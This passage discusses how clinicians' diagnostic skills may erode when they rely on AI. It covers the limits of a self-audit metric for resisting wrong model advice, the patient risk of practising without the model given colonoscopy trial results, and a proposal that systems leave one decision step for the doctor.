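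Loss of skill could also make the self-audit misleading. Suppose that several years later, the same clinician logs another 200 cases and is right when the model is wrong in only 6 of them, down from 16. If they keep their own answer in 4 of the 6, their RSR is 67%, up from 50%. They resist bad advice at a higher rate than before, but they now correct the model in only 4 cases instead of 8. The log should also track the accuracy of the clinician's first answers.

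Regular practice without the model would be a better measure of skill, but it could harm patients where the model is useful. In a randomised trial that Sánchez cites, AI raised the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%, so switching it off could leave some adenomas undetected. Testing clinicians on recorded cases with known outcomes avoids this problem, but it can't assess skills such as steering the colonoscope.

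According to Shahaf (2026), in *בני אדם טועים יותר* ("Humans err more"), Shahar Shelly, who developed SHAKED, warned that doctors' ability to think without help may atrophy and suggested that systems leave one step of each decision for the doctor to complete. This might preserve the skill needed for that step, but doctors would still need to practise the others.
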